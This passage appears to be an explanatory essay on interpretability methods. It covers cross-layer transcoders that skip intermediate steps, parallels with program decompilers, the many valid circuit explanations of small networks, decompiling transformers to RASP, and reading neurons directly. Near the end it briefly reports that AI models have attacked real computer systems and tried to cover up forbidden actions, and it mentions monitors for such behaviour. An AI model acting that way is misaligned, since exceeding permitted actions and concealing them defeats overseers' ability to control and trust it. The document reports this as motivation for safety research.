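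Under enough pressure to be sparse, the cross-layer transcoder used eight first-layer features and none in the second layer. Four of the features correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and each writes the intermediate values and the final result together. The other four detect a pair whose values are equal and cancel outputs that shouldn't appear. Each input that makes the expression true activates one feature, and each input that makes it false activates two or three. Lange and colleagues describe the result as a lookup table because it recognises combinations of inputs without combining intermediate results.

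A researcher who read this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network computes $i$ directly from the inputs. For $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, both $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. Setting $e$ to 0 in the second layer's input lowers $i$ to 0. The transcoder predicts that $i$ would stay at 1, because in the transcoder $i$ doesn't depend on $e$.

The cross-layer transcoder matches both layers exactly but still gets the connection between them wrong, so matching every layer, which Ameisen and colleagues had hoped would help, isn't enough here. A per-layer transcoder can't take the same shortcut because it has to predict the second layer's output from features that read the residual stream after the first layer.

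The usual intervention test could also miss the error. If a researcher suppresses one of the four features for true inputs and applies the change to everything the feature writes in both layers, this sets the second layer's output directly. $i$ then changes as the transcoder predicts, whatever the network would have computed. Applying the change only to the first layer would be a better test, because the network's own second layer would then respond to the new intermediate values. $i$ would fall to 0, although the transcoder predicts no change.

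### A one-step substitute written out

The shortcut is easier to see in a version with simpler weights. The following formula is made up for illustration and isn't the solution that Lange and colleagues' transcoder learned:

$$\begin{aligned} \hat{\imath} ={}& \mathrm{ReLU}\big((a-b) + (c-d) - 3\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big((a-b) - (c-d) - 3\big)\\ &+ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-(a-b) + (c-d) - 3\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-(a-b) - (c-d) - 3\big). \end{aligned}$$

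When both pairs differ, $a-b$ and $c-d$ are each 2 or $-2$. One of the four sign choices makes both parts positive, so its term is $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, and the other three terms are 0. When only one pair differs, the largest value inside any ReLU is $2 + 0 - 3 = -1$, so the sum is 0. When neither differs, every term is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The formula matches the network on all 16 inputs without computing either XOR separately.

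The two can disagree on other numbers.

| $a, b, c, d$ | Network | One-step substitute |
|---|---|---|
| $1, -1, 1, -1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $1, -1, 1, 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $1.1, -1, 1, 1$ | 0.1 | 0 |
| $2, -1, 1, 1$ | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, $a - b$ is 3, so $e$ is 2 and the network's result is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$. In the substitute, the largest value inside a ReLU is $3 + 0 - 3 = 0$, so every ReLU outputs 0. The substitute's answer looks more sensible, because `c` and `d` are equal and the expression should be false, but a researcher who wants to know where the network fails needs a substitute that fails in the same place.

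### Why training favours the shortcut

The reason is the sparsity penalty, which Ameisen and colleagues define for cross-layer transcoders as

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the output vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researchers choose. The function $\tanh$ rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1.

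Suppose a feature writes a vector of length $r$ to each of $N$ layers. The length of the joined vector is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \dots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}.$$

If $N$ separate features wrote the same vectors, their lengths would add up to $rN$. For 16 layers, the single feature counts as $4r$ and the separate features as $16r$. Lange and colleagues point out that extra output vectors therefore add little to the sparsity penalty. Under a TopK rule they add nothing, because the rule only fixes the number of active features.

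Because $\tanh$ levels off, the difference is larger. The table assumes that $\lambda = 1$ and that $c\,r\,a_i^{\ell} = 1$ for every feature.

| Layers written to | Penalty for separate features | Penalty for one shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.05 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 12.19 | 1.00 |

A shallow computation often needs far more units than a deep one, but the penalty rises only with the number of active features. A lookup table can have a great many features with only one active at a time. In the XOR network, a copy of the neurons has three active features when the expression is true: one for each XOR and one for the result. A transcoder could instead give each input with at least one differing pair its own first-layer feature, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c + d - 3)$ for $1, -1, 1, 1$. This would be the only active feature, and it would write all the values for that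 input.

| Inputs | How many | Active features in a copy of the neurons | Active features in the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The lookup table needs 12 features and the copy needs five, but the lookup table has fewer active on average. Lange and colleagues' transcoder had about two active features per input, more than in either column. They rescaled the activations before training, which changes what counts as zero, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

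A language model has far too many possible inputs for a complete lookup table. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that their network has only 16 possible inputs and that a transcoder may have to learn more of the intermediate structure in larger settings. The penalty favors transcoders that skip steps, but we can't infer from it how often training produces them.

### Signs of the shortcut in language models

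If early features perform some of the computation of later layers, a cross-layer transcoder should have many active features in early layers and few in later ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text. They trained transcoders with 10,000 features per layer, about 12 to 15 of them active on average. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, otherwise trained the same way, had similar numbers of active features across layers.

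Other models show different patterns. In 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers at several organisations reported that the number of active features in their transcoders generally rose through the network and dropped sharply in the last few layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token and let training divide them among the layers. The number per layer peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, where the MLP's output is particularly hard to reconstruct, and fell to 0.9 in the last layer.

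A surplus in the first layer is therefore not a general property of cross-layer transcoders. But the Qwen results show a milder version of this effect. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features, although its output is easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues connect this with Lange and colleagues' point that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. They give the same reason for the small numbers of active features in the last layers, whose outputs come partly from earlier features.

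Lange and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They used several dozen prompts, including well-known texts that the model may have memorised, invented prompts and ordinary sentences. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The total grew roughly evenly through the network with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder.

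This comparison is less controlled than the one on GPT-2, because the two sets of transcoders for Gemma came from different projects. It also can't distinguish features that wrongly skip intermediate steps from features that legitimately span many layers. If several layers together produce one feature without using any intermediate result, a cross-layer transcoder correctly represents it once, in an early layer. Both kinds of feature can last from layer 0 to layer 10 and look the same. Lange and colleagues call their evidence from language models indirect.

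### Two accounts of one licence

The choice of transcoder can change how a researcher explains a model's behavior. The MIT licence, a short text included with a lot of free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty when given the words that precede it. Lange and colleagues asked whether the model only recalls the text or also uses its general knowledge of language.

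The per-layer transcoders suggest that the model uses both. One group of late features promotes words such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". Another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, including "edit", "build" and "sell". Only "sell" fits both groups. In this account, the model's general grammar mechanisms remain active, and a few features specific to the licence adjust their prediction.

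Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs in the cross-layer transcoder's graph. The graph has a feature that promotes "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list. Both take their input mainly from features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active almost everywhere. This graph suggests that the model has memorised the passage and recalls it without using much general grammar.

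To test the verb features on other text, Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that didn't. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with verb lists and in none of the others. They then pushed the features in the opposite direction, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". When they did the same with a licence they had invented, the predictions moved towards words such as "publishing" and "printing".

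These tests make it unlikely that the verb features are specific to the MIT licence. The change from "sell" to "selling" is weaker evidence that the network has a separate step for present-tense verbs. The features write in a direction that makes such verbs more likely, so subtracting that direction should make them less likely even if the network has no corresponding unit. A stronger test would be to find the neurons that compute the verb information and show that the prediction depends on them.

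Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right. The model may recall the licence from a shallow lookup table, in which case it doesn't perform the intermediate steps that the per-layer transcoders show. Their argument about the penalty makes an error by the cross-layer transcoder more plausible, but it doesn't establish that there is one in this case.

In an online discussion of the work, one reader suggested that the example might show only that this transcoder had missed one feature in the middle of the network. Lange replied that the example was meant to show this kind of omission, and that the sparsity penalty encourages it. The group was working on more case studies to support this. Without those, one licence and one trained transcoder aren't enough to show how common such omissions are.

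### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the cross-layer transcoder and the XOR network give different answers. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on inputs unlike the training data, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and $-1$, as in the last two rows of the table for the one-step substitute.

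Lange thought this was a good test and agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the network on new data, but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than that. Two models could both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught at school. They would give the same answer to every input, yet a circuit taken from one would be a false description of the other. The reader didn't object to this definition but still cared only about wrong predictions.

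Someone else in the discussion thought a single layer could represent the XOR computation faithfully, since one MLP can compute the whole expression. Lange answered that one layer can reproduce the outputs but can't be faithful to a two-step circuit.

For the XOR network, whether new inputs can expose the error depends on which inputs are allowed. If `a` to `d` must each be 1 or $-1$, the 16 training examples are the only possible inputs, and a one-step replacement can be right on all of them. If the inputs can be any numbers, no finite one-step replacement can match the network on every input.

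Every one-step account of this network makes wrong predictions for some real numbers. When $c - d$ is 0 and $a - b$ increases from 0, the network's output stays at 0 until $a - b$ reaches 2 and then rises. When $c - d$ is 2, the output starts to rise when $a - b$ is 1, and nothing changes at 2. On a graph of $a - b$ against $c - d$, the points where the output starts to rise follow the line $a - b = 2$ only while $c - d$ is between $-1$ and 1, and then turn a corner. A feature that reads the inputs directly switches on along an infinite straight line, and adding up such features can't produce a line that stops at a corner.

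That argument doesn't apply to Lange's two ways of multiplying, or to `sum_loop` and `sum_formula`, which agree on every input. But claims about mechanism can still be tested in those cases. If a model multiplies by repeated addition, changing the running total halfway through should change the answer, while a model that uses another method may have no running total to change. Similarly, setting $e$ to 0 shows that the one-step account of the XOR network gets the mechanism wrong, without any new input.

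Someone who only wants to forecast a model's answers could reasonably ignore a difference that no input reveals, but it matters to anyone who plans to edit the model or monitor an intermediate step. Monitoring $e$ would be useful in the XOR network, but someone who saw only the cross-layer transcoder's graph would have no reason to think that the final result depends on $e$.

### Tests and possible fixes

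Lange and colleagues recommend comparing the number of active features in early and late layers, looking for layers where neurons are active but no features are, and checking whether per-layer transcoders give a different circuit. The most direct test is to interrupt the connection between two layers. The behaviour should break if the second layer needs the first layer's result, but survive if both layers merely add to the same feature. The test is easy in the XOR network because each value has its own place in the residual stream. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the direction that carries the intermediate value, and they can't get it from a cross-layer transcoder that has skipped the step.

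Lange and colleagues also suggested changes to training but had not tested them systematically. One is to penalise large differences in the number of active features between layers, although this could force features into a layer that does little. Another is to reward features whose activations follow those of the network's neurons.

A third option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would also greatly reduce the computation needed for training. In an 80-layer model, a full cross-layer transcoder needs output vectors for 3,240 pairs of starting and target layers, while a limit of five layers per feature would reduce this to about 400. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath listed such a limit as an open question in 2025, as a way to save computation. The limit would stop an early feature from bypassing most of the network, but not from skipping a step between neighbouring layers.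 The XOR network has only two layers, so a limit of five would have no effect on it.

Lange and colleagues consider the most promising fix to be adding up the lengths of a feature's output vectors instead of measuring the length of the joined vector. A feature that writes to 16 layers would then count as $16r$, the same as 16 separate features. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The features' output vectors varied more in length, which made the penalty harder to adjust.

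The shape of the penalty may explain part of this result. If the sum of the lengths is still passed through a single $\tanh$, the penalty for one feature can't exceed 1 (with $\lambda = 1$), however many layers it writes to. In the earlier example with 16 layers, the shared feature would still have a penalty of about 1, and the separate features a total of 12.19. Applying $\tanh$ to each output vector separately would remove this advantage, but the two descriptions would at best have equal penalties, so the penalty still wouldn't favor the one that follows the network's steps.

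Zhuo and colleagues have since compared two cross-layer transcoders, each with 360 active features in total. One spread them evenly, with exactly 10 in each of the 36 layers, and the other could divide them freely among the layers.

| | 10 in every layer | 360 divided freely |
|---|---|---|
| Average reconstruction error | 27.64% | 27.07% |
| Replacement score | 0.577 | 0.617 |
| Layers reconstructed better than by the other | 9 | 27 |

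The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through features, not error terms. Dividing the features freely among the layers improved both overall measures, but the last nine layers, which lost most of their features, became slightly worse. A developer choosing by these measures would have no reason to even out the layers.

Neither measure tests for skipped steps. The cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network has no reconstruction error, so all the influence passes through its features and its replacement score would be 1, the maximum. The per-layer transcoders, which found the right mechanism, would score no higher. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that cross-layer transcoders generally achieve better replacement scores than per-layer ones on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. That is good evidence that they leave less of the computation unexplained,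 but part of the advantage could come from skipping steps. Measuring that part would require a test that changes the network's intermediate values so that its later layers have to respond.

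## What the original structure of a network would be, 2025 and 2026

The work on decompilers suggests an argument against relying on replacement models:

1. Many differently organised mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.
2. A selection rule, such as "fewest gotos" or "fewest active features", picks one of them.
3. Nothing in the rule favours the way the original is organised.

If all three premises are true, the structure of the chosen version is no evidence about the structure of the original, though the two could match by luck. The rule would have produced the same version whichever possible original was the real one. DREAM, for example, can print the same nested loops whether the programmer wrote one loop or two.

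### The premises applied to networks

The same behaviour can come from different structures, and this is at least as true of networks as of programs. A decompiler works from the whole binary, whereas a transcoder is normally trained only on a layer's recorded inputs and outputs, without using the layer's weights.

Two tiny made-up networks show how much those values leave open. Both read a number $x$, and in both the first layer computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The residual stream keeps $x$ and $y$ in separate places, so the second layer can read either. In network A it reads $y$, and in network B it goes back to $x$:

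$$z_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1), \qquad z_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ in both networks | $z$ in A after setting $y$ to 0 | $z$ in B after setting $y$ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The networks agree on every value for every $x$. Transcoders trained for the second layer of each network therefore get identical data, and if they start from the same random weights, they learn identical features. Features that read $y$ misdescribe B, features that read $x$ misdescribe A, and features that read a mixture misdescribe both. A researcher can tell the networks apart by changing $y$ or looking at the weights, but the transcoder's training involves neither.

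The premise that a rule picks one candidate is only roughly true of networks, because the choice also depends on chance. A decompiler usually gives the same output each time it runs, but a transcoder's features depend partly on its random starting weights. In Gemma 3 4B, most features did not reappear when training began from different weights.

The claim that nothing in the rule favours the original can mean that the rule never refers to the original's steps. That is true of the usual transcoder loss, which is why networks A and B get the same transcoder. The claim can also mean that the rule finds the original's structure no more often than chance would, which is often false. At least 1,401 of the 1,530 coreutils functions on which Yakdan and colleagues tested DREAM contained no goto, so a ban on gotos gives the right number of gotos for most functions without reference to the source code.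 Similarly, a sparsity penalty finds the right units when the network's own mechanism is sparse, as it did for Olah's absolute-value layer before he repeated one data point.

The argument therefore shows that a small error and a short description are not enough to establish that a replacement model is right. It doesn't show that replacement models are usually wrong. Support for a replacement model has to come from experiments on the network or from knowledge of what trained networks tend to look like.

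### Source code and the computation that runs

The argument's main weakness is its use of the word "original". Researchers judge a decompiler's output against the source code, but a replacement model has to match the network itself, which is what runs.

These targets can conflict. When SAILR merged the two calls to `refresh` in `schedule_job`, its output moved closer to the source and further from the optimised binary, which contains both calls. Someone who treated a network as SAILR treats a binary would leave out something that the network does.

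Most of the differences between decompilers also don't change the steps the program carries out, whereas a replacement model with the wrong mechanism is more like `sum_formula` replacing a binary that uses a loop. Decompilers' poor scores against source code are therefore weak evidence about replacement models, because they measure how far the output is from the original source code, and a network has no source code of that kind.

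Interpretability researchers want to predict what a model will do on a new input, find the part to change, or choose a value to monitor, and all of these depend on the computation the network actually runs. Suppose training has left a connection that does no good and occasionally causes a mistake. An account of the network that omits this connection would be simpler, but it would be wrong in exactly the cases where the connection causes a mistake.

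Some researchers look for something like source code behind a network's weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study connections that may exist only because a network has to pass many features through too few dimensions. For example, suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows at 120 degrees to one another, and a later layer reads each feature along its own arrow. Each reading then also includes $-0.5$ times each of the other two features.

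| Active features (each with strength 1) | What the later layer reads | What it would read without interference |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1, -0.5, -0.5$ | $1, 0, 0$ |
| First and second | $0.5, 0.5, -1$ | $1, 1, 0$ |

A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the interference does no harm while only one feature is active. When two are active, both come out at half strength. The actual network has the $-0.5$ connections. A diagram that leaves them out is a kind of source code, because it describes what the network would do with more room.

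Turner and colleagues call a connection interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They score each connection in a one-layer transformer by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. They therefore don't need to assume a set of "real" weights behind the network's own, as they would if they defined interference as the difference between the two. Removing the irrelevant connections would leave the computation much as it was, but removing the harmful ones would change what the network does, so the result would describe an improved network.

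### Training, approximation and intermediate values

Basque and colleagues could switch off one GCC optimisation at a time and watch particular gotos disappear. Each optimisation also preserves the program's behaviour, so it makes sense to reverse it. Training, by contrast, has no list of passes to undo. Researchers can save copies of a network during training, but the behaviour changes from one copy to the next. Building an equivalent of SAILR for networks would require some other knowledge of how training arranges them.

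A neural network has no source code to compare against, so researchers also can't score a replacement model the way they score a decompiler with CFGED, except on networks whose steps are known, such as the XOR network.

Replacement models also only approximate the network. Allowing errors admits more candidate mechanisms, including some that could never reproduce the network exactly. The premise that matching behaviour does not establish matching structure is therefore stronger for networks than for programs.

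Researchers can read and change a network's intermediate values, but an analyst can do the same with a binary, so this access gives researchers no advantage over decompilation. A debugger can pause a program after any instruction, display its registers and memory, and change them. Suppose someone runs `sum_loop` with `n = 4`, pauses it after two rounds, when the total is 3, and changes the total to 100. The function then returns 107, whereas `sum_formula` has no running total to change.

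A debugger can't show whether the programmer wrote `report_inside` or `report_after`, but that question is only about the source code. Experiments can settle much more about the computation that runs, in both binaries and networks. In a binary, the analyst already knows what each machine instruction does and which register it uses, while in a network someone first has to find the neurons or the direction that carry the value.

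### Whether a network has only one mechanism

A network's weights completely determine its arithmetic, so in that sense the computation it runs is unique. But researchers want a description much shorter than millions of multiplications, and several short descriptions may fit the same arithmetic. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations pass the standard checks, using networks small enough to let the researchers search through the possible explanations.

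One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed `a XOR b`. The researchers looked for explanations of it in two ways. In the first, they ran every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network removed. They kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly and looked for ways to label their neurons as logic gates. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with the values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm.

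They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. Starting from two algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches between algorithm and neurons, including some for each algorithm.

A made-up network with one hidden layer shows how this can happen. It has three neurons,

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad w = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b),$$

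and its output is $0.5 + 0.5u - 1.5v - 0.5w$.

| $a, b$ | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron $v$ is active when both inputs are 1, and $w$ is active when neither is. Neuron $u$ takes three values, but a logic gate outputs only two, so $u$ can be read in two ways. If 1 and 2 both count as "on", $u$ means "at least one input is 1", and the network computes "at least one, but not both". If only 2 counts as "on", $u$ duplicates $v$, and the network computes "neither both nor none". Both readings match the network's output on all four input pairs.

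With inputs 0 and 1, setting $u$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. Under the first reading the output should fall to 0, and under the second it should not change, because $u$ was already "off". Neither reading fully describes what the network does with $u$, because both treat a sum as a logic gate.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches in the search that started from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, had fewer explanations, perhaps because fewer neurons were free to duplicate work. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

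Méloux and colleagues consider several replies, including that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They point to an earlier dispute about a method for finding variables in networks. Critics warned that the method's interventions could activate normally dormant pathways, so that the explanation would misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered, in part, that the explanation still worked for prediction and control. Similarly, two formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

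Another reply is to set stricter requirements for explanations. Choosing the simplest candidate was not enough in these experiments, because many tied or differed by a single neuron. Méloux and colleagues think it would help to require that an explanation cover all of the network's states, with a justification for anything left out. They accept that large language models may behave differently from their tiny networks, but they want anyone who relies on that possibility to explain why the problem would disappear.

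Another reason not to treat all 45,500 explanations as rivals is that the full network may use several circuits together, even if each could compute XOR on its own. Finding 85 sufficient circuits therefore doesn't mean there are 85 equally good answers about which parts the network uses. The result does rule out the common inference that a circuit must be the mechanism because it passes the usual tests, since many other circuits may pass them too.

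### Transformers decompiled into short programs

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) applies decompilation directly to neural networks. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. In the paper's version, `select` scores how relevant each earlier position is, `aggregate` uses those scores to average values from the positions, and other operations stand for MLPs and the final prediction.

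Their method has two stages:

1. They rewrite the whole transformer as a RASP program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the network. If the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by fixed linear ones, the program computes exactly the same outputs.
2. They remove every part whose absence hardly changes the output, and replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations, such as "same token" or "previous position", where possible.

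For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the exact program for a four-layer network was 16,201,616 lines long, and the one for a single-layer network was 56. The second stage shortened both to three lines. The short program calculates each character's share of the string and chooses the character with the largest.

Another program copies a list in which no number occurs twice. It first records, at each position, the number that came just before. To continue the copy, it finds the position whose recorded number matches the one it has just written, and outputs the number at that position. For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, after writing 23 it finds the position where 23 is recorded as the previous number, and writes the 6 that is there. This would fail if 23 occurred twice, because two positions would match. Theorists had already predicted that transformers copy such lists in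 this way.

Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if its answer matches the network's on at least 90% of inputs, with longer answers having to match at every position. They call this causal faithfulness, although the score compares only outputs. Success depended largely on whether the network worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The best networks for eight algorithmic tasks did, and all eight yielded short programs. No short programs came from the best networks for parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols, which failed on longer inputs. Of 17 simple formal languages, 14 had networks that worked on longer inputs, and nine of those could be decompiled.

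They then trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, changing only the random seed. The table gives the number of distinct computation graphs, which record the parts of each network that remained after pruning, and the number of distinct programs.

| Task | Decompiled, out of 10 | Distinct graphs | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 6 | 1 |
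| Three interleaved bit strings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated numbers | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying in reverse | 9 | 5 | 4 |

For the task of finding the most frequent character, ten networks gave seven graphs but only one program. The same algorithm can be in different layers or attention heads, and the program doesn't record where. Under Méloux and colleagues' definition, the same algorithm in a different place is a different explanation. Someone editing the network needs to know the place, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the network solves the task.

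Ten matching programs don't prove that ten networks work alike, because the same method, with the same preference for short programs, produced them all. But the method can find different programs for the same task. It found four in seven networks trained to copy lists without repeated pairs. Among the programs from other networks trained on that task, one built a table of three-symbol sequences in a per-position step, and another used only `select` and `aggregate`. Pruning the same network repeatedly gave fairly stable results. For 10 of 21 networks, every successful run led to the same program, and for 17 the graphs differed only by parts added or removed.

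The final programs reproduced the networks' behaviour closely, agreeing with them on about 95% of inputs on average. The evidence that they match the networks' structure is good but less direct, because the networks learned their weights in training and nobody knows their true algorithms. However, most of each short program comes from cutting down the network itself, so the paths that remain exist in the network. This connects the program to the original more strongly than a transcoder, which learns its own units. It is still uncertain whether the parts that were cut also contribute on some inputs, and whether the named operations that replace MLPs work the way the MLPs did.

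The method has not yet been applied to large language models, and Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a short program. They also tried to decompile copies of two networks saved during training. The method failed on most copies saved before the final one, so the copies did not show step by step how the algorithm for each task formed.

### Networks written to a stated design

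In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write the weights of a small network in one reply, without training it or running any code. Such a network comes with a description of what each part is for, which trained networks lack. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) used such networks to test whether a reader can recover a known design.

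The network plays a simplified version of Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra gave only 815 of its 20,486 weights nonzero values, and only six of the first layer's 32 units do anything. According to Astra's stated design, the first layer works out where the ball will land and the second moves the paddle there.

Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the network separately into Python. The models received the weights and the game's rules and source code. They were allowed to analyse the weights with Python, but not to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

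Their explanations also agreed with each other and with the stated design. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which the network ignores. The models recovered both behaviour and structure, and the structure could be checked against the design, a check that RASP decompilation lacked. Astra was reading a network it had written itself, so Opus 5.5's agreement is better evidence. Only an instruction kept the models from running the network, but another agent later confirmed that neither had run it.

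The same two models decompiled three weaker networks, written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5. The weakest scored 1 point on average, compared with about 500 for Astra's network. The decompiled programs also matched these networks in every tested state, including their mistakes. The programs describe the computation that runs, whereas a decompiler that aimed for what the author meant to write might have corrected the mistakes.

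Such networks are much easier to read than trained ones. Astra's units behave like switches because many of the weights are in the hundreds. In a network trained on the same game, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and half are smaller than 0.08 in size. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and showed Astra the weights, Astra mostly recovered the layout of the board. In one game, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra identified the game as Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts, but described the player as catching moles by stepping on them and avoiding the hitting action. So for trained networks, Astra recovered where things are, which a simple heatmap of the first layer also shows, but not the full behaviour or the mechanism.

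Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks written to a design could serve as test cases for interpretability methods. For instance, researchers could check whether a transcoder trained on the Breakout network has units that track the ball. They add that success on such networks might not carry over to normally trained ones, and the gap between their two results is a good reason for caution.

### Reading neurons without a replacement

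Researchers could also avoid choosing among replacements by studying the network's own neurons instead of training a replacement. The case for transcoders depends partly on the belief that neurons are too muddled to read. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, questions this belief by examining both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output.

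One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely in answers to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the other about the author of a Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread across neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but these neurons generally represented related concepts.

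Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether neurons are useful. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

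In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits rather than a second model trained to approximate the network. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly.

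One clear advantage of neurons over transcoder features is that we know neurons exist in the network. Using them reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide which neurons to include in an account and how to describe them. The example with $u$, $v$ and $w$ had two readings even though it used the network's own neurons.

A faithful account in terms of neurons may also be very long. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Listing them all would be rather like printing a program's assembly code, which describes what runs but leaves the reader to work out how it is organised.

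Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a complete explanation of a network as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had long aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by splitting it into readable components and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

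Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read that reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. These reasons change what researchers need from transcoders, but they aren't evidence that transcoders are unfaithful. A monitor can be useful if its signal reliably precedes bad behaviour, even if nobody knows what mechanism produces it.

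An investigator who explains an incident by saying that the model acted because of a particular belief or instruction is making a claim about the computation that ran. The investigator can test that claim without a complete account of the network, by changing the relevant activations and running the same case again. A replacement model can help identify which activations to change, but the test must be run on the original network.
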